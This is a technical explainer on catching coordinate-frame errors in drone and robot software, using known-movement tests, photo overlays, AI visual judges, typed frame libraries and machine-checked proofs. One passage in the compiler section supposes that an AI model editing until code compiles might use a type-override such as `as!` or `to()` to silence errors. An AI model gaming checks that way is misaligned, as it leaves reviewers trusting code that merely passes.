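Dobbins and Grossmann's cubes were ambiguous because the observers didn't know which way the cubes were turning. If they had known that a cube was turning left, they could have worked out its tilt. Microscopists use the same principle when they tilt a specimen in a known direction. *Outcome of the First Electron Microscopy Validation Task Force Meeting* concludes that determining a structure's handedness requires either a tilt experiment or enough detail to see it directly.

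A drone can make a known movement too, such as hovering level in one place and turning slowly to its left with a tree in the camera's view. The tree doesn't move, so its mark on the map must stay still.

Let α be the tree's true direction from the drone and θ the drone's heading, both measured anticlockwise from east. The tree is then at an angle of α − θ from the drone's nose.

| Code | Direction on the map | As the drone turns left |
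|---|---|---|
| Correct | (α − θ) + θ = α | tree stays still |
| Rotation transposed | (α − θ) − θ = α − 2θ | tree swings clockwise |
| Sign of "left" missed | −(α − θ) + θ = 2θ − α | tree swings anticlockwise |
| Both mistakes | −(α − θ) − θ = −α | tree stays still |

Either mistake alone makes the tree move round the drone at twice the speed of the turn, which is easy to notice. If the code has both mistakes, the tree stays still but in the wrong place, because the whole map is a consistent mirror image. A tree to the north-east, for example, appears in the south-east. The reviewer therefore also has to check the position of at least one real object.

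### Drawing over a photograph

A photograph provides a reference that doesn't depend on the code. The program converts an object's map position to camera coordinates (x, y, z) and draws a marker on the drone's photo. For a simple camera, the marker belongs f·x/z pixels to the right of the centre and f·y/z pixels below it, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, the marker for the obstacle at (1, 2, 5) should be 200 pixels right and 400 down.

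If the code gets the sign of "left" wrong, the marker appears 200 pixels left of the centre instead, 400 pixels from the obstacle. If the code uses the transposed heading matrix, the marker would be 1,138 pixels left of the centre, outside a photo 1,920 pixels wide.

This check works only if the map position comes from a tape measure, a survey or another outside source. If the program computed it from the same photo, the check just converts the position to the map and back, so the marker lands exactly on the obstacle even if both conversions share a mistake. RViz can also draw its 3D scene over a camera image, and the same caution applies.

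A single photo can't confirm distance. The point (2, 4, 10) is twice as far away as the obstacle but falls on the same pixel. A second photo from another position would show them at different pixels.

### Comparing pictures without labels

Reviewers who expect a picture to be right may not look hard enough for errors. To counter this, the program can draw its result twice, once unaltered and once with left and right swapped, and show the two in random order without labels. The reviewer then picks the one that matches a photo or sketch of the real scene. If the reviewer can't tell the two apart, the picture needs to be improved. A reviewer who is guessing has a 1 in 32 chance of picking the unaltered version every time across five different scenes.

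Glen and colleagues' software makes a similar comparison, but with labels. It draws the outlines of the activity scan over the original anatomical scan and over its mirrored version, so a reader can see which version's brain folds the outlines follow. They recommend several ways of comparing scans on screen, including switching between them and sliding one across the other like a curtain. They report that a researcher first noticed the flips while looking through data, before any automatic check existed.

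This kind of comparison can reveal a flip or a large turn, but people judge exact angles less well. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed people two views of an object and asked which of nine angles between 0° and 180° it had turned through. They were right 56.5% of the time, and their errors were typically small, such as confusing 30° with 45°.

### AI models as viewers

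A reviewer may want to show the picture to an AI model instead. The most encouraging evidence is in *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a benchmark in which models edit programs that build 3D objects. An AI judge looked at pictures of each object before and after the edit and decided whether the edited object met a list of requirements. The judge agreed with a person on 90.4% of 210 items. All the judges tested were less accurate when they read the code rather than looking at pictures, because code that seems correct can still tilt a part the wrong way.

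The researchers also tried several ways of giving models feedback on their edits. The figures are the share of edits that met every requirement:

| Feedback | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| Model rereads its code | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| Model views its own pictures | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| Another model reports which requirements failed | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Another model describes what is wrong | 85.6% | 83.0% |

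Strong models that viewed their own pictures seldom changed anything, averaging at most 0.6 revisions. They averaged at least 2.7 when a separate model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed the pictures, although Luna was much worse at editing than either of them. Using the editing model as the reviewer in a fresh conversation worked about as well, at 83.0% and 83.3%. Asking a model in a separate conversation to describe what it sees is therefore better than asking the model that wrote the code whether its picture looks right.

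These judges could compare each object with the original from the same camera positions, which the drone's reviewer may not be able to do. Most of the requirements also concerned visible changes to parts, and the results don't show how well the judges would spot a reversed turn.

Models do worse on tests that concentrate on rotation. Wang and colleagues showed 12 models two views of an object. On average, the models could tell whether it had turned 87.8% of the time, but correctly judged whether the turn was small, medium or large only 40.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Asked for the exact angle, the three models examined most closely answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time. They did so even without the pictures. The strongest of the 12 was GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so newer models may do better. The test also ignored the direction of the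 turn, which a transposed rotation matrix reverses.

Coloured axes help people, but there is little evidence that they help models. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) asked models to count the blocks of each colour in a 3D figure. Even with coordinate axes drawn on the pictures, 12 open-weight models averaged below 1% accuracy. The best model tested got 7.2% of the figures right, and people got 93.3%. Counting blocks is a different task from reading a frame, so this result only warns that axes may not help models with the latter.

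More pictures may not help much either. *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find nine kinds of defect in computer-generated objects. Six views (four around the object, one from above and one from below) worked about as well as 14. The best of the 12 models agreed less well with the reference labels than trained people did. Only 1.5% of the objects had the wrong pose or placement, so the study offers little evidence on how well models detect that defect.

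*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) comes closest to the drone's missed sign. Its pairs of images show either the same object after a rotation or a mirrored version. It tested the components that turn images into numbers, not complete chat models. The middle layers distinguished the two cases better than the final layers. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal numbers judged rotations more accurately than the model did in its answers. Models may therefore extract the relevant information from a picture and still answer incorrectly.

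For the drone, asking a model whether the F is normal, backwards or a line is probably better than asking whether the rotation is correct. None of these studies tested that question, so the reviewer should also try the model on deliberately wrong pictures. If it approves both the normal F and the backwards one, its approval is not evidence that the rotation is correct. In the block study, three models that received no images scored 51% on one task by answering 0 to every question.

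## Letting the compiler track coordinate frames

Tests and pictures check what a program produces on particular inputs. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, can reject some frame errors before the program runs at all. Suppose the drone's map already contains the tree, at (16.79, 10.23, 1), and the camera has just detected the obstacle at (1, 2, 5). The software needs the distance between them, and someone writes

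```
gap = length(tree - obstacle)
```

This subtracts a camera position from a map position. The result is about 18 m, although the tree and the obstacle are 5 m apart.

Every value in a program has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the compiler uses types to decide which operations to allow. Here both positions have the same type, a list of three numbers, so the compiler has no reason to object. A frame type adds the name of the frame:

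```
tree:      Point<Map>
obstacle:  Point<Camera>

gap = length(tree - obstacle)                   # rejected
gap = length(tree - camera_to_map(obstacle))    # accepted
```

With these labels, code that subtracts points in different frames won't compile until someone converts one point to the other's frame. The compiler checks labels rather than numbers, so the check covers every position and heading of the drone.

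Transforms have types too. The conversion from body to map is a `Transform<Body, Map>`, which accepts body coordinates and returns map coordinates. The compiler rejects C·R, because R produces map coordinates and C accepts only camera coordinates. Inverting or transposing a matrix swaps its two labels, so `R.T @ b` doesn't compile either. That expression was one of the drone's two original mistakes, and it passed the distance, determinant and cross-product checks.

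### Three labels in Gator

Geisler and colleagues, whose rabbit picture showed how plausible a frame error can look, built the language Gator to prevent such errors. It adds types to GLSL, a common language for graphics processor programs. A Gator type such as `cart3<world>.point` has three parts: the frame (`world`), the kind of object (`point`) and the coordinate scheme (`cart3`, ordinary x, y and z coordinates).

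They argue that a program needs all three. For example, suppose the drone's obstacle is a bird flying straight ahead of it at 1 m/s, so the bird's velocity in the body frame is (1, 0, 0). A velocity is a direction with a size, so converting it to the map frame takes only the rotation, which gives (0.866, 0.5, 0). If the program treats the velocity as a point, it also adds the drone's position, and a frame label can't prevent this error because the frame is correct. The velocity becomes (10.87, 4.5, 3), and the bird appears to be flying at 12 m/s.

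The coordinate scheme matters if the drone has a range sensor that reports a distance and two angles. The sensor would give the obstacle's position in the body frame as (5.48 m, −11.3°, −21.4°) instead of (5, −1, −2). Both use three numbers to describe a point in the body frame, but subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

The coordinate scheme matters constantly in graphics because programs switch between three coordinates and four, where the fourth is 1 for a point and 0 for a direction. Gator's conversion function has one version for points and another for directions, and the compiler picks the one that matches the type. Gator also rejects the sum of two points, which has no geometric meaning.

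Gator can write conversions as well as check them. A programmer writes `fragPos in world`, and the compiler searches the declared transforms for a chain that leads to the world frame, much as ROS does with its tree of frames. Any two such chains should give the same result. The compiler doesn't check this, because the matrix values usually change at run time, but the one-step-or-two property from earlier can test it.

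Surface normals, the directions at right angles to a surface, get their own type. They need one because uneven stretching requires a different conversion for normals than for other directions. For example, a slope that runs along (1, −1) has the normal (1, 1). Doubling the x coordinates makes the slope run along (2, −1). Converting the normal the same way gives (2, 1), which is not at right angles to the slope because their dot product is 3. The correct normal is (½, 1), whose dot product with (2, −1) is 0. For a pure rotation the two conversions agree, so the drone doesn't need this type. Geisler and colleagues instead say normals need their own type because the ordinary conversion for directions leaves out the shift, but a shift doesn't affect a normal. The type is still useful, but the rules behind it need checking too, because a compiler enforces whatever rules somebody gives it.

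### Eight renderers

Geisler and colleagues used Gator to write eight programs that draw common visual effects, such as fog, reflections and shadows. To draw shadows, a program first has to work out which surfaces the lamp's light reaches. In GLSL, a programmer can easily apply the usual chain of matrices, which converts positions to the camera's frame instead of the lamp's and puts the shadows in the wrong places. In Gator, the programmer labels the lamp's matrices once and asks for positions in the lamp's frame.

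The eight programs each used between four and six frames, with 44 automatic conversions in total. Two of them also needed Gator's `as!` command, which overrides the type checker. They used it nine times between them, mainly to work around compiler limitations, including a bug that made the compiler reject b = −b.

The labels disappear when the program compiles, so only the automatic conversions could slow it down. Geisler and colleagues compared each program with a hand-written GLSL version over 60 rounds, and the average speeds differed by at most about two frames per second. Only the program that draws an image on a surface showed a statistically significant difference. In the published averages, the Gator version was faster, at 95.8 frames per second against 93.8 for GLSL, although the accompanying text treats the difference as a slowdown.

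Speed is therefore a weak objection. But the researchers wrote all eight programs themselves and did not count the errors that the types prevented, so the benefit is harder to judge than the effect on speed.

### Finding frames in existing robot code

Most robot software has no frame labels, and adding them to an old project is a lot of work. Kate and colleagues built PhysFrame, which infers the labels from C++ code written for ROS. It relies on ROS naming conventions, in which "map" is the map frame, "base_link" is the robot's body, and a name ending in "_optical" belongs to a camera frame with the same axes as the drone's. The researchers also searched the start-up files of more than 2,200 projects for unwritten conventions, such as pairs of frames that nearly always have the same orientation.

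PhysFrame tracks only rotations made up of quarter turns. It records which way each axis points after such a rotation and marks any other rotation as unknown. When a program multiplies an unknown rotation by a known one, PhysFrame keeps the known part. It can therefore track the drone's change of axes from camera to body, but not the 30° heading.

Their main example is a bug in code that connects ORB-SLAM2 to ROS. ORB-SLAM2 builds a map from camera images while working out where the camera is. Its axes are x right, y down and z forward, while both ROS frames involved have x forward, y left and z up. The code computed G·R, where R is the camera's rotation and G is the change of axes. It should have computed G·R·Gᵀ, which changes the axes, applies the rotation and changes the axes back.

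The code builds G from three matrices. After each multiplication, PhysFrame works out where axes that started as forward, left and up would point:

| Step in the code | x axis | y axis | z axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the camera's rotation R | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Multiply by the first matrix | forward | up | right |
| Multiply by the second matrix | left | up | forward |
| Multiply by the third matrix | right | down | forward |
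| ROS convention for the result | forward | left | up |

The last two rows disagree, so PhysFrame reports an error. The corrected code, which includes Gᵀ, passes. Checking the determinant would not have caught the error, because G·R is a valid rotation. A known-answer test would have caught it. If the camera hasn't turned, R is the identity, and the code returns G, a 120° turn, instead of no turn.

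PhysFrame should also detect the drone's missing minus sign if the program stores the matrix C as constants in C++. Without it, the camera's x axis points left, while the ROS convention requires it to point right. Frame labels alone can't reveal this error, because they contain only the frame's name, not the directions of its axes.

### 190 reports

Kate and colleagues ran PhysFrame on 180 ROS projects from GitHub. It took 52 seconds per project on average and reported 190 inconsistencies in 100 of the projects. The researchers checked each report by hand and judged 154 (81%) correct, counting doubtful cases as false alarms.

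| Report | Total | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Data without a frame label | 108 | 92 |
| Transform name with parent and child swapped | 33 | 29 |
| Incorrect transform | 17 | 8 |
| Missing label for a child frame | 12 | 8 |
| Error in the tree of frames | 12 | 12 |
| Sensor with no offset or rotation | 6 | 3 |
| Transform from a frame to itself | 2 | 2 |

The 81% mostly reflects missing labels, which are much easier to detect than wrong geometry. For incorrect transforms, the reports most relevant to the drone, PhysFrame was right less than half the time. All nine false alarms were in start-up files, while all four reports of incorrect transforms in C++ code were correct. One likely cause of the false alarms is that PhysFrame treats a quarter turn as a change of axis convention, when sometimes an engineer has mounted a part sideways.

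No developer confirmed a new bug of this kind either. Of the eight correct reports of an incorrect transform, one was about a bug the developers already knew about, three were in projects that had been inactive for two years, and four received no reply. Across all categories, Kate and colleagues sent developers 52 reports and got 18 answers. Developers acknowledged or fixed the problem in 15 of those cases and declined in the other three.

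Missing labels can still cause errors. One program published satellite positions without labeling their frame. Another program then treated the receiver as if it were at the robot's origin, which gives wrong positions if the receiver is mounted anywhere else. The 29 swapped names could mislead anyone who reuses the code, for the same reason that "from parent to child" does.

Programmers can run PhysFrame without adding labels or knowing geometry, but a lack of warnings is little evidence that the code is correct. Kate and colleagues acknowledge that the tool misses errors and raises false alarms. They expect a complete check would be possible if programmers declared the frames themselves.

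### The word "unsafe"

Programmers can already use Rust, a general-purpose language with a strict compiler, to track coordinate frames at compile time. *Sguaba*, from the defence technology company Helsing, announces a free Rust library in which every position carries its frame. Helsing wrote the library for engineers who would rather not think about linear algebra.

The announcement gives an example much like the drone's. A pilot sees an object 400 m away, 20° to the right of the aircraft's nose and 10° above it, and wants its latitude and longitude. The program defines one frame for the aircraft's body and another for compass directions around the aircraft. It then builds two transforms, one from the aircraft's position and one from its orientation, and chains them. If the programmer chains them in the wrong order, the program doesn't compile. Angles also include their unit, so the programmer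 has to write whether 20 means degrees or radians.

The compiler can't check where the aircraft is, though. If the program passes in the position of a different aircraft, all the labels still match and the answer is wrong. Helsing's *Crate sguaba*, the library's documentation, says this is why most functions that create a transform require the keyword `unsafe`, which in Rust normally marks code whose use of memory the compiler can't check. Helsing calls the new use "a slight abuse" but has found it valuable for showing where frame errors are most likely. In the example, a comment beside each `unsafe` gives the programmer's claim, such as that a given position is the origin of a given frame.

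This helps a reviewer who knows little geometry. The reviewer can search for one word to find the places where the program declares how two frames are related, then compare the plain-English comments there with the convention sheet and the real drone. However, the comments may not match the numbers beside them.

The drone's program would have to change some conventions to use the library. Helsing's documentation lists an east-north-up map-style frame, which was still missing at the time of the announcement, but the library's body frame is forward, right and down. The obstacle's body coordinates would therefore be (5, 1, 2) instead of (5, −1, −2), and the program would need new code for the camera's axes.

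Sguaba also doesn't distinguish between the same frame at different times. Suppose the camera detects the obstacle while the drone is heading 30°, but the program converts the position after the drone has turned to 40°, using the new heading. The transforms for the two headings have the same type, so the code compiles, but the computed position is 89 cm from the true one. Helsing sees no obvious remedy, because a moving aircraft would need a new type for every moment.

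Helsing reports that the library has been "immensely useful" internally for eliminating coordinate errors, but gives no figures.

### A graphics library with and without types

*Type-safe(r) model of geometry in 3D graphics* (Dahlström, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, gives a more detailed evaluation. It describes Retrofire, a Rust library for drawing 3D scenes. Dahlström first wrote the library with ordinary vectors, then rewrote nearly all of it with frame types out of frustration with geometry bugs.

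Retrofire uses fewer labels than Gator because it combines the frame and the coordinate scheme in one label. It also handles the fourth coordinate internally, so programmers don't have to choose between 0 and 1. Whether the scheme needs its own label depends partly on how much the library does for the programmer.

The types helped find at least one hidden bug when Dahlström rewrote a camera routine with stricter labels. But the library's own rotation functions contained a sign error that went unnoticed for some time. The tests missed it because they were wrong too. Frame types can't catch this kind of error because a turn of 30° and a turn of −30° have the same type.

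To measure how frame labels affect performance, Dahlström made a second version of Retrofire without them and used both versions to draw a sphere at five levels of detail. Typical drawing times differed by less than 1%, and compile times didn't differ meaningfully. The thesis also includes one short graphics routine written in both styles. The typed version is only slightly longer. In the untyped version, questions such as whether the lamp's position is in the right frame have to be written as comments, which the compiler can't check.

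Ease of use is less certain, because Dahlström was the only person to judge it. Posts on programming forums brought in likes but no comments on using the library. The thesis is frank about several annoyances:

- A function that builds a rotation can't tell which frames it connects, so the programmer has to add the labels afterwards.
- Temporarily removing one line can leave the compiler unable to work out the types in others.
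- Error messages can be very long. In one case the compiler gave up on printing the name of a type and saved it to a separate file.

With Retrofire's default labels, the compiler also accepts code that mixes up two objects' coordinates. Every object in a scene has its own frame, but all these frames share the label `Model`. Programmers can avoid this problem by defining extra labels, just as Sguaba's users define a frame for each aircraft.

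### Geometry first, coordinates second

Labels prevent a program from mixing coordinates, but the programmer still writes formulas using coordinates. Grassmann, a language that Collin and colleagues designed, lets the programmer write the geometry without coordinates. The programmer chooses axes in a separate step, and the language then generates the arithmetic.

The earlier example of an area shows the difference. Two vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 2), span a square with an area of 4. Now turn the axes by 45° and make the first one twice as long. In the new axes, the same vectors have the coordinates (0.71, −1.41) and (0.71, 1.41), and the usual area formula gives

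0.71·1.41 − (−1.41)·0.71 = 2.

The formula gives the area in cells of the new grid, and each cell now has an area of 2, so the square's area is still 4. A programmer who works directly with coordinates has to remember the size of a cell. In Grassmann, the area is a geometric object, and it becomes a number only when the programmer chooses a unit.

Collin and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the generated arithmetic agrees with the coordinate-free meaning no matter which axes the programmer chooses. A proof checker has verified some of the results. On small benchmarks, the generated code was at most 10% slower than the reference versions.

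For the drone, a proof like this covers the step from geometry to numbers, where many of its sign and ordering errors arise. It doesn't show that the chosen axes match the hardware. If the programmer declares that the camera's second axis points up when it points down, Grassmann will calculate correctly with the wrong axis. Grassmann is also a small research language, and Collin and colleagues have left out features that would be useful in a larger program.

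### Which of the drone's errors a compiler would catch

The next table assumes that the drone's program uses frame types throughout.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Camera position subtracted from a map position | caught |
| `R.T` used instead of `R` | caught |
| C·R instead of R·C | caught |
| Drone's position not added | caught if points and directions have different types |
| Heading, tilt and roll multiplied in the wrong order | caught if each frame in between has its own label |
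| Degrees used as radians | caught if angles have their own type |
| Function that builds R returns Rᵀ | missed |
| Sign of "left" missed in C | missed |
| Quaternion order wxyz read as xyzw | missed |
| Cook's typo in the matrix | missed |
| Drone's pose from a different moment | missed |

The compiler catches errors in how the program combines its transforms, but it misses errors in the transforms themselves because it can't check whether a declaration is correct. The known-answer tests can catch those. The drone needs only two declarations, one for how the camera is mounted and one for the drone's position and orientation, and the north-facing and nose-down tests exercise both. The rest of the program may use those transforms in hundreds of places, too many to test by hand, and the compiler checks every one.

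Compiler checks on coordinate frames work only if nobody overrides the labels. Gator allows this with `as!`, and Retrofire's `to()` gives a value a new frame without changing its numbers. Programmers sometimes need these overrides, but they are also the quickest way to get rid of an error message. An AI model that keeps editing until the code compiles may well use one where it should have converted the coordinates. Retrofire's `to()` also has ordinary uses, so it stands out less than Sguaba's `unsafe`. A reviewer should search for these overrides and ask for a reason for each.

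### Cost and adoption

Few programmers use frame types, even though the idea is old. Kate and colleagues cite a system from 2001 that checked frames in programs built on one library. SafeGI, a C++ library with frame labels for graphics, dates from 2010. But Dahlström reviewed popular graphics software, including Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot, and found that none of it tracked frames and all of it used the same type for points and directions.

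Dahlström suggests that graphics programmers distrust anything that might slow their code down. The measurements from Gator and Retrofire give little support to that worry, at least for labels that disappear when the program compiles. Labels still take people's time, because someone has to define the frames, label the data where it enters the program and make sense of the error messages. Labels also spread, because a function that accepts a labelled point usually needs a label itself. An AI model can write much of this code, so the extra work is easier to accept than it was when people wrote every line.

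There is still no good measurement of the benefit, and none of these projects compared how many frame errors programmers make with and without the types. The case for the types rests on the errors they rule out by design and a few bugs the projects found. That is probably enough to justify them in a new Rust project with many frames. For a short script with three frames, the convention sheet and two known-answer tests may be a better use of time.

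The drone's examples are in Python, which ignores type annotations at runtime, so the developers would need a separate type checker or would have to move the geometry into another language. If they do neither, names such as `R_map_from_body` give a reader the same information, but the program will still run when the names don't match.

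## Proving a transform correct

Frame types don't check one important function, which converts the drone's quaternion into the matrix R. Tests can check it for only some orientations, but a proof covers them all. Textbooks prove such formulas on paper, but those proofs are little help to a reviewer who can't follow the algebra. A proof assistant is software that can check the algebra for the reviewer.

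### Trusting the statement instead of the argument

In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), people write mathematical statements and their proofs in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. Programs called tactics search for the steps, and an AI model can propose them too. Because the kernel checks whatever they produce, a poor tactic or model can't get a false statement accepted unless the kernel has a bug, though it may fail to find a proof.

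The reviewer therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the argument. It is also worth checking that the proof is complete, because Lean lets a user skip a step by writing `sorry` and gives only a warning. Both systems have a command that lists what a theorem assumes, including any skipped steps.

The mathematics article *Re-Ordering the Generalized Hofstadter Functions G, H, and Beyond* (2026) comes with Rocq files that contain all its proofs. Any reader can recheck the proofs and confirm that they rely on no added axioms. The article still warns that the readable text may contain mistakes made in copying from the files. Similar mistakes can occur between a Lean file and the code on a drone.

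### Cook's nineteen theorems

In June 2026, a reader reported the typo in Cook's printed rotation formula, and Cook tested whether an AI model would find it. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write Lean code verifying the post's two formulas, one for converting a quaternion to a matrix and one for converting back, without mentioning an error. As he recounts in *Quaternion Rotations, Claude, and Lean*, Claude found that one subscript differed between the printed matrix and the Python code, treated the Python as correct, and proved that version.

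Cook had asked for a proof of the printed formula, which contained a typo. Claude correctly decided to prove a different statement, and explained the decision in its reply. But someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the file could have gone on using the printed formula.

Lean would not have accepted a proof of the printed version. For the quaternion (1, 2, 3, 4)/√30, the typo makes the matrix's third column (11, 6, 2)/15, whose squared length is 161/225, or about 0.72, instead of 1. But a proof can fail either because the statement is false or because the attempt was poor. Claude's first attempt failed even with the right formula, and Cook had to paste in error messages and have Claude regenerate the code four times before the file worked. In *Formalizing a ring theorem with Lean 4 and Claude*, he mentions another theorem for which he never got a working proof from Claude.

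The finished file contains 19 theorems:

| What the theorems cover | Number | Also true of Rᵀ? |
|---|---|---|
| Each column has length 1 | 3 | yes |
| Different columns are at right angles | 3 | yes |
| Each row has length 1 | 3 | yes |
| Different rows are at right angles | 3 | yes |
| Four sums of diagonal entries equal 4q₀², 4q₁², 4q₂² and 4q₃² | 4 | yes |
| Three differences of opposite entries equal 4q₀q₁, 4q₀q₂ and 4q₀q₃ | 3 | no, the signs change |

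The proofs are short. For the first two columns, Claude's proof is the single line `linear_combination 4 * q1 * q2 * h`, where h is the assumption that the quaternion has unit length. Lean multiplies out the dot product of the columns and confirms that it equals

4q₁q₂ · (q₀² + q₁² + q₂² + q₃² − 1).

The bracket is zero for a unit quaternion, so the columns are at right angles.

Lean doesn't check the comments in the file. One mentions nine dot-product identities, but the file contains twelve. Another describes the last group of theorems as the conversion from a matrix back to a quaternion, but they prove only facts about the numbers used in that conversion. None of them contains a square root or a sign function, which the conversion needs.

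The missing theorem would be that converting any unit quaternion q to a matrix and back gives q or −q. This is false for Cook's Python code, which fails on exact half turns, where q₀ = 0. Anyone trying to prove the theorem would get stuck on that case and have to change the code or exclude half turns from the statement.

### Eight matrices that fit the same theorems

The first 16 theorems would also hold if R were replaced by its transpose. Transposing swaps rows and columns, and the theorems put the same conditions on both. It leaves the diagonal unchanged, so the four sums don't change either.

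Changing the sign of one or more of q₁, q₂ and q₃ throughout the formula for R gives seven wrong matrices that also pass. The quaternion still has unit length, so the rows and columns still pass, and the diagonal doesn't change because it contains only squares. Changing all three signs gives the transpose, which places the drone's obstacle 5.1 m from its true position.

The last three theorems do depend on these signs, but they can't show which signs are right. One of them is

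2(q₂q₃ + q₀q₁) − 2(q₂q₃ − q₀q₁) = 4q₀q₁.

This holds for any four numbers, whether or not they describe a rotation. If Cook's post had used the transposed matrix, Claude could have typed the two entries in the opposite order, with −4q₀q₁ on the right, and Lean would have accepted that as well, so the proof doesn't show that the convention typed in is the right one.

No theorem gives the determinant either, so showing that the matrix is not a reflection takes an extra argument. For the quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0), the four sums are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which makes every diagonal entry 1. The columns have length 1, so their other entries must be 0, and R is the identity, with determinant +1. Any other unit quaternion can be reached from this one by changing it continuously, and the determinant then changes continuously too. The rows and columns allow only +1 and −1, so the determinant stays at +1. UC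 Berkeley's *A Proof of the Quaternion Rotation Representation* contains a short proof by Ken Shoemake that also combines preserved lengths with continuity.

The file also never defines R as a single object. Each theorem spells out the entries it needs, so the entry with the typo in the printed version appears in seven theorems. A reader has to compare all seven to be sure they use the same matrix. Defining R once at the top would avoid this.

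### A statement that would settle the matter

A better theorem connects the matrix to what the quaternion is supposed to do. Write (0, v) for the quaternion whose last three numbers are the vector v, and q\* for q with the signs of its last three numbers changed. The usual rule for rotating v is to multiply it by q on the left and by q\* on the right. The statement then has two parts:

```
General rule.  For every unit quaternion q and every vector v:

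      (0, R(q) v)  =  q · (0, v) · q*          where i · j = k

Physical case.  For the quarter turn h = (√½, 0, 0, √½):

      R(h) (1, 0, 0)  =  (0, 1, 0)

      A level drone that faces east and turns 90° to its left
      faces north.
```

The general rule determines all nine entries of R. Setting v to (1, 0, 0), for instance, gives the first column. Multiplying out q · i · q\* gives

(0, q₀² + q₁² − q₂² − q₃², 2(q₁q₂ + q₀q₃), 2(q₁q₃ − q₀q₂)).

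The last two numbers match Cook's matrix exactly. The second number equals Cook's 2(q₀² + q₁²) − 1 because the four squares add up to 1. Cook's typo and each of the seven matrices with wrong signs would violate the rule.

The rule also excludes mirrors without a separate theorem about the determinant. The product of (0, u) and (0, v) is (−u·v, u × v), which contains both the dot product and the cross product. If u and v are rotated first, the product is

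q·(0, u)·q\* · q·(0, v)·q\* = q·(0, u)·(0, v)·q\*,

because q\*·q = 1. Rotating before multiplying therefore gives the same result as rotating afterwards, so R preserves lengths, angles and cross products. Only a rotation does that.

The physical case is necessary because the general rule depends on what the multiplication sign means. With the flipped multiplication, the rule is true of Rᵀ instead, and Lean would accept the proof. But for the quarter turn, Rᵀ sends (1, 0, 0) to (0, −1, 0), which is south, so the physical case can't be proved for Rᵀ.

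This still covers only the step from quaternion to matrix. The missed sign error for "left" is in C, the change of axes from camera to body. To cover that step too, the file can define the whole conversion and state the known answers as theorems, such as the obstacle being at (11, 9, 1) when the drone faces north. Proving one known answer establishes no more than calculating it exactly would, but it is useful because the theorem uses the same definition as the general rule.

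### Proved libraries and their conventions

Researchers have been proving facts about rotations for years, and they usually start from a fuller definition than Cook's file. *A Free Group of Rotations of Rank 2* (2022), written for the proof system ACL2(r), includes the determinant condition in its definition of a rotation matrix. Affeldt and Cohen (2017), in *Formal Foundations of 3D Geometry to Model Robot Manipulators*, define a rotation by angle α about an axis u by what it does to three perpendicular directions u, j and k:

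- u stays where it is
- j moves to cos α · j + sin α · k
- k moves to −sin α · j + cos α · k

They prove that this is equivalent to the matrix definition. A reader can check the list with a hand and a pen, because it specifies that a positive turn takes j towards k. Their library, written in what is now Rocq, also covers quaternions, shifts and a factory robot arm with four joints.

Other libraries overlap with it. De Lima, Galdino and colleagues built a general theory of quaternions in the PVS proof assistant. The theory includes Hamilton's quaternions as a special case and is part of NASA's public proof library. *Formal Analysis of Robotic Cell Injection Systems using Theorem Proving* (2018) is closer to the drone. It uses another proof assistant, HOL Light, to relate the camera, stage and image frames of a robot that injects substances into cells.

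Code that uses a proved library still depends on a choice of convention. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2017 library to cover a method that a humanoid robot uses to estimate which way is up. The paper writes vectors as rows, so each row of its rotation matrix is one of the robot's axes, whereas the drone's axes are the columns of its R. Anyone who copied the library's matrix into the drone's code would get the transpose of R, even though the library's proofs are correct.

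The row convention also changes formulas. The paper that introduced the method uses S(ω)v, where S(ω) is a matrix built from the turning rate, while Affeldt and colleagues write −vS(ω). The order and sign differ, but the two expressions have the same value. A reviewer comparing the paper with the proof could easily take the minus sign for a mistake.

Someone told only that the tilt estimator has a machine-checked proof would probably assume that Affeldt and colleagues proved more than they did. Their main theorem establishes that the error in the estimated vertical always settles at either zero or a value that corresponds to an estimate pointing exactly opposite to the true vertical. The original paper also claims that almost every starting point leads to zero. Affeldt and colleagues have not yet formalized that claim, but they did prove that an error that starts near zero stays near zero.

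### Proofs about frames in NASA code

Other researchers have proved that programs use their frames consistently. For *Certifying Domain-Specific Policies*, Lowry, Pressburger and Rosu built a checker for programs that use a NASA library for planetary geometry. Their main example is a 13-line program that calculates how far Saturn appears from the point directly above an observer on Earth. It must allow for the Earth's rotation and the time Saturn's light takes to arrive.

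The checker gives each rotation a starting and a final orientation, and each shift a starting and a final frame. As with frame types, rotations and shifts combine only if these labels match. The user labels the program's inputs, and the checker works out every other label. It proved the Saturn program consistent in 1,284 small steps and rejected versions the researchers had broken on purpose. Checking took too little time to measure for programs of up to about 100 lines, and 1.3 to 2.2 seconds for programs of 1,000 lines.

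Consistent frames don't guarantee a correct answer. The program finds the direction to Saturn by subtracting the observer's position from Saturn's. If it subtracted them in the opposite order, every label would still match under the checker's rules, but the direction would be reversed. The program would place a planet that is 60° from overhead at 120°, below the horizon.

Denney and Fischer worked on harder code in *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software*. Engineers on NASA's Constellation programme drew diagrams of a spacecraft's navigation system, and a commercial tool turned the diagrams into code. Such code is hard to read. In one program, a variable called `sin_theta` held the spacecraft's speed.

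Their tool, AutoCert, looks for patterns, such as nine assignments that fill in a particular rotation matrix. It creates small logical statements that must be true if the code meets its requirements, and automatic theorem provers try to prove them. For 201 lines of code and five requirements about frames, AutoCert produced 80 such statements, and the provers proved them all. One of the rules they used also underlies the drone's product R·C, in which the matrix that acts later is on the left.

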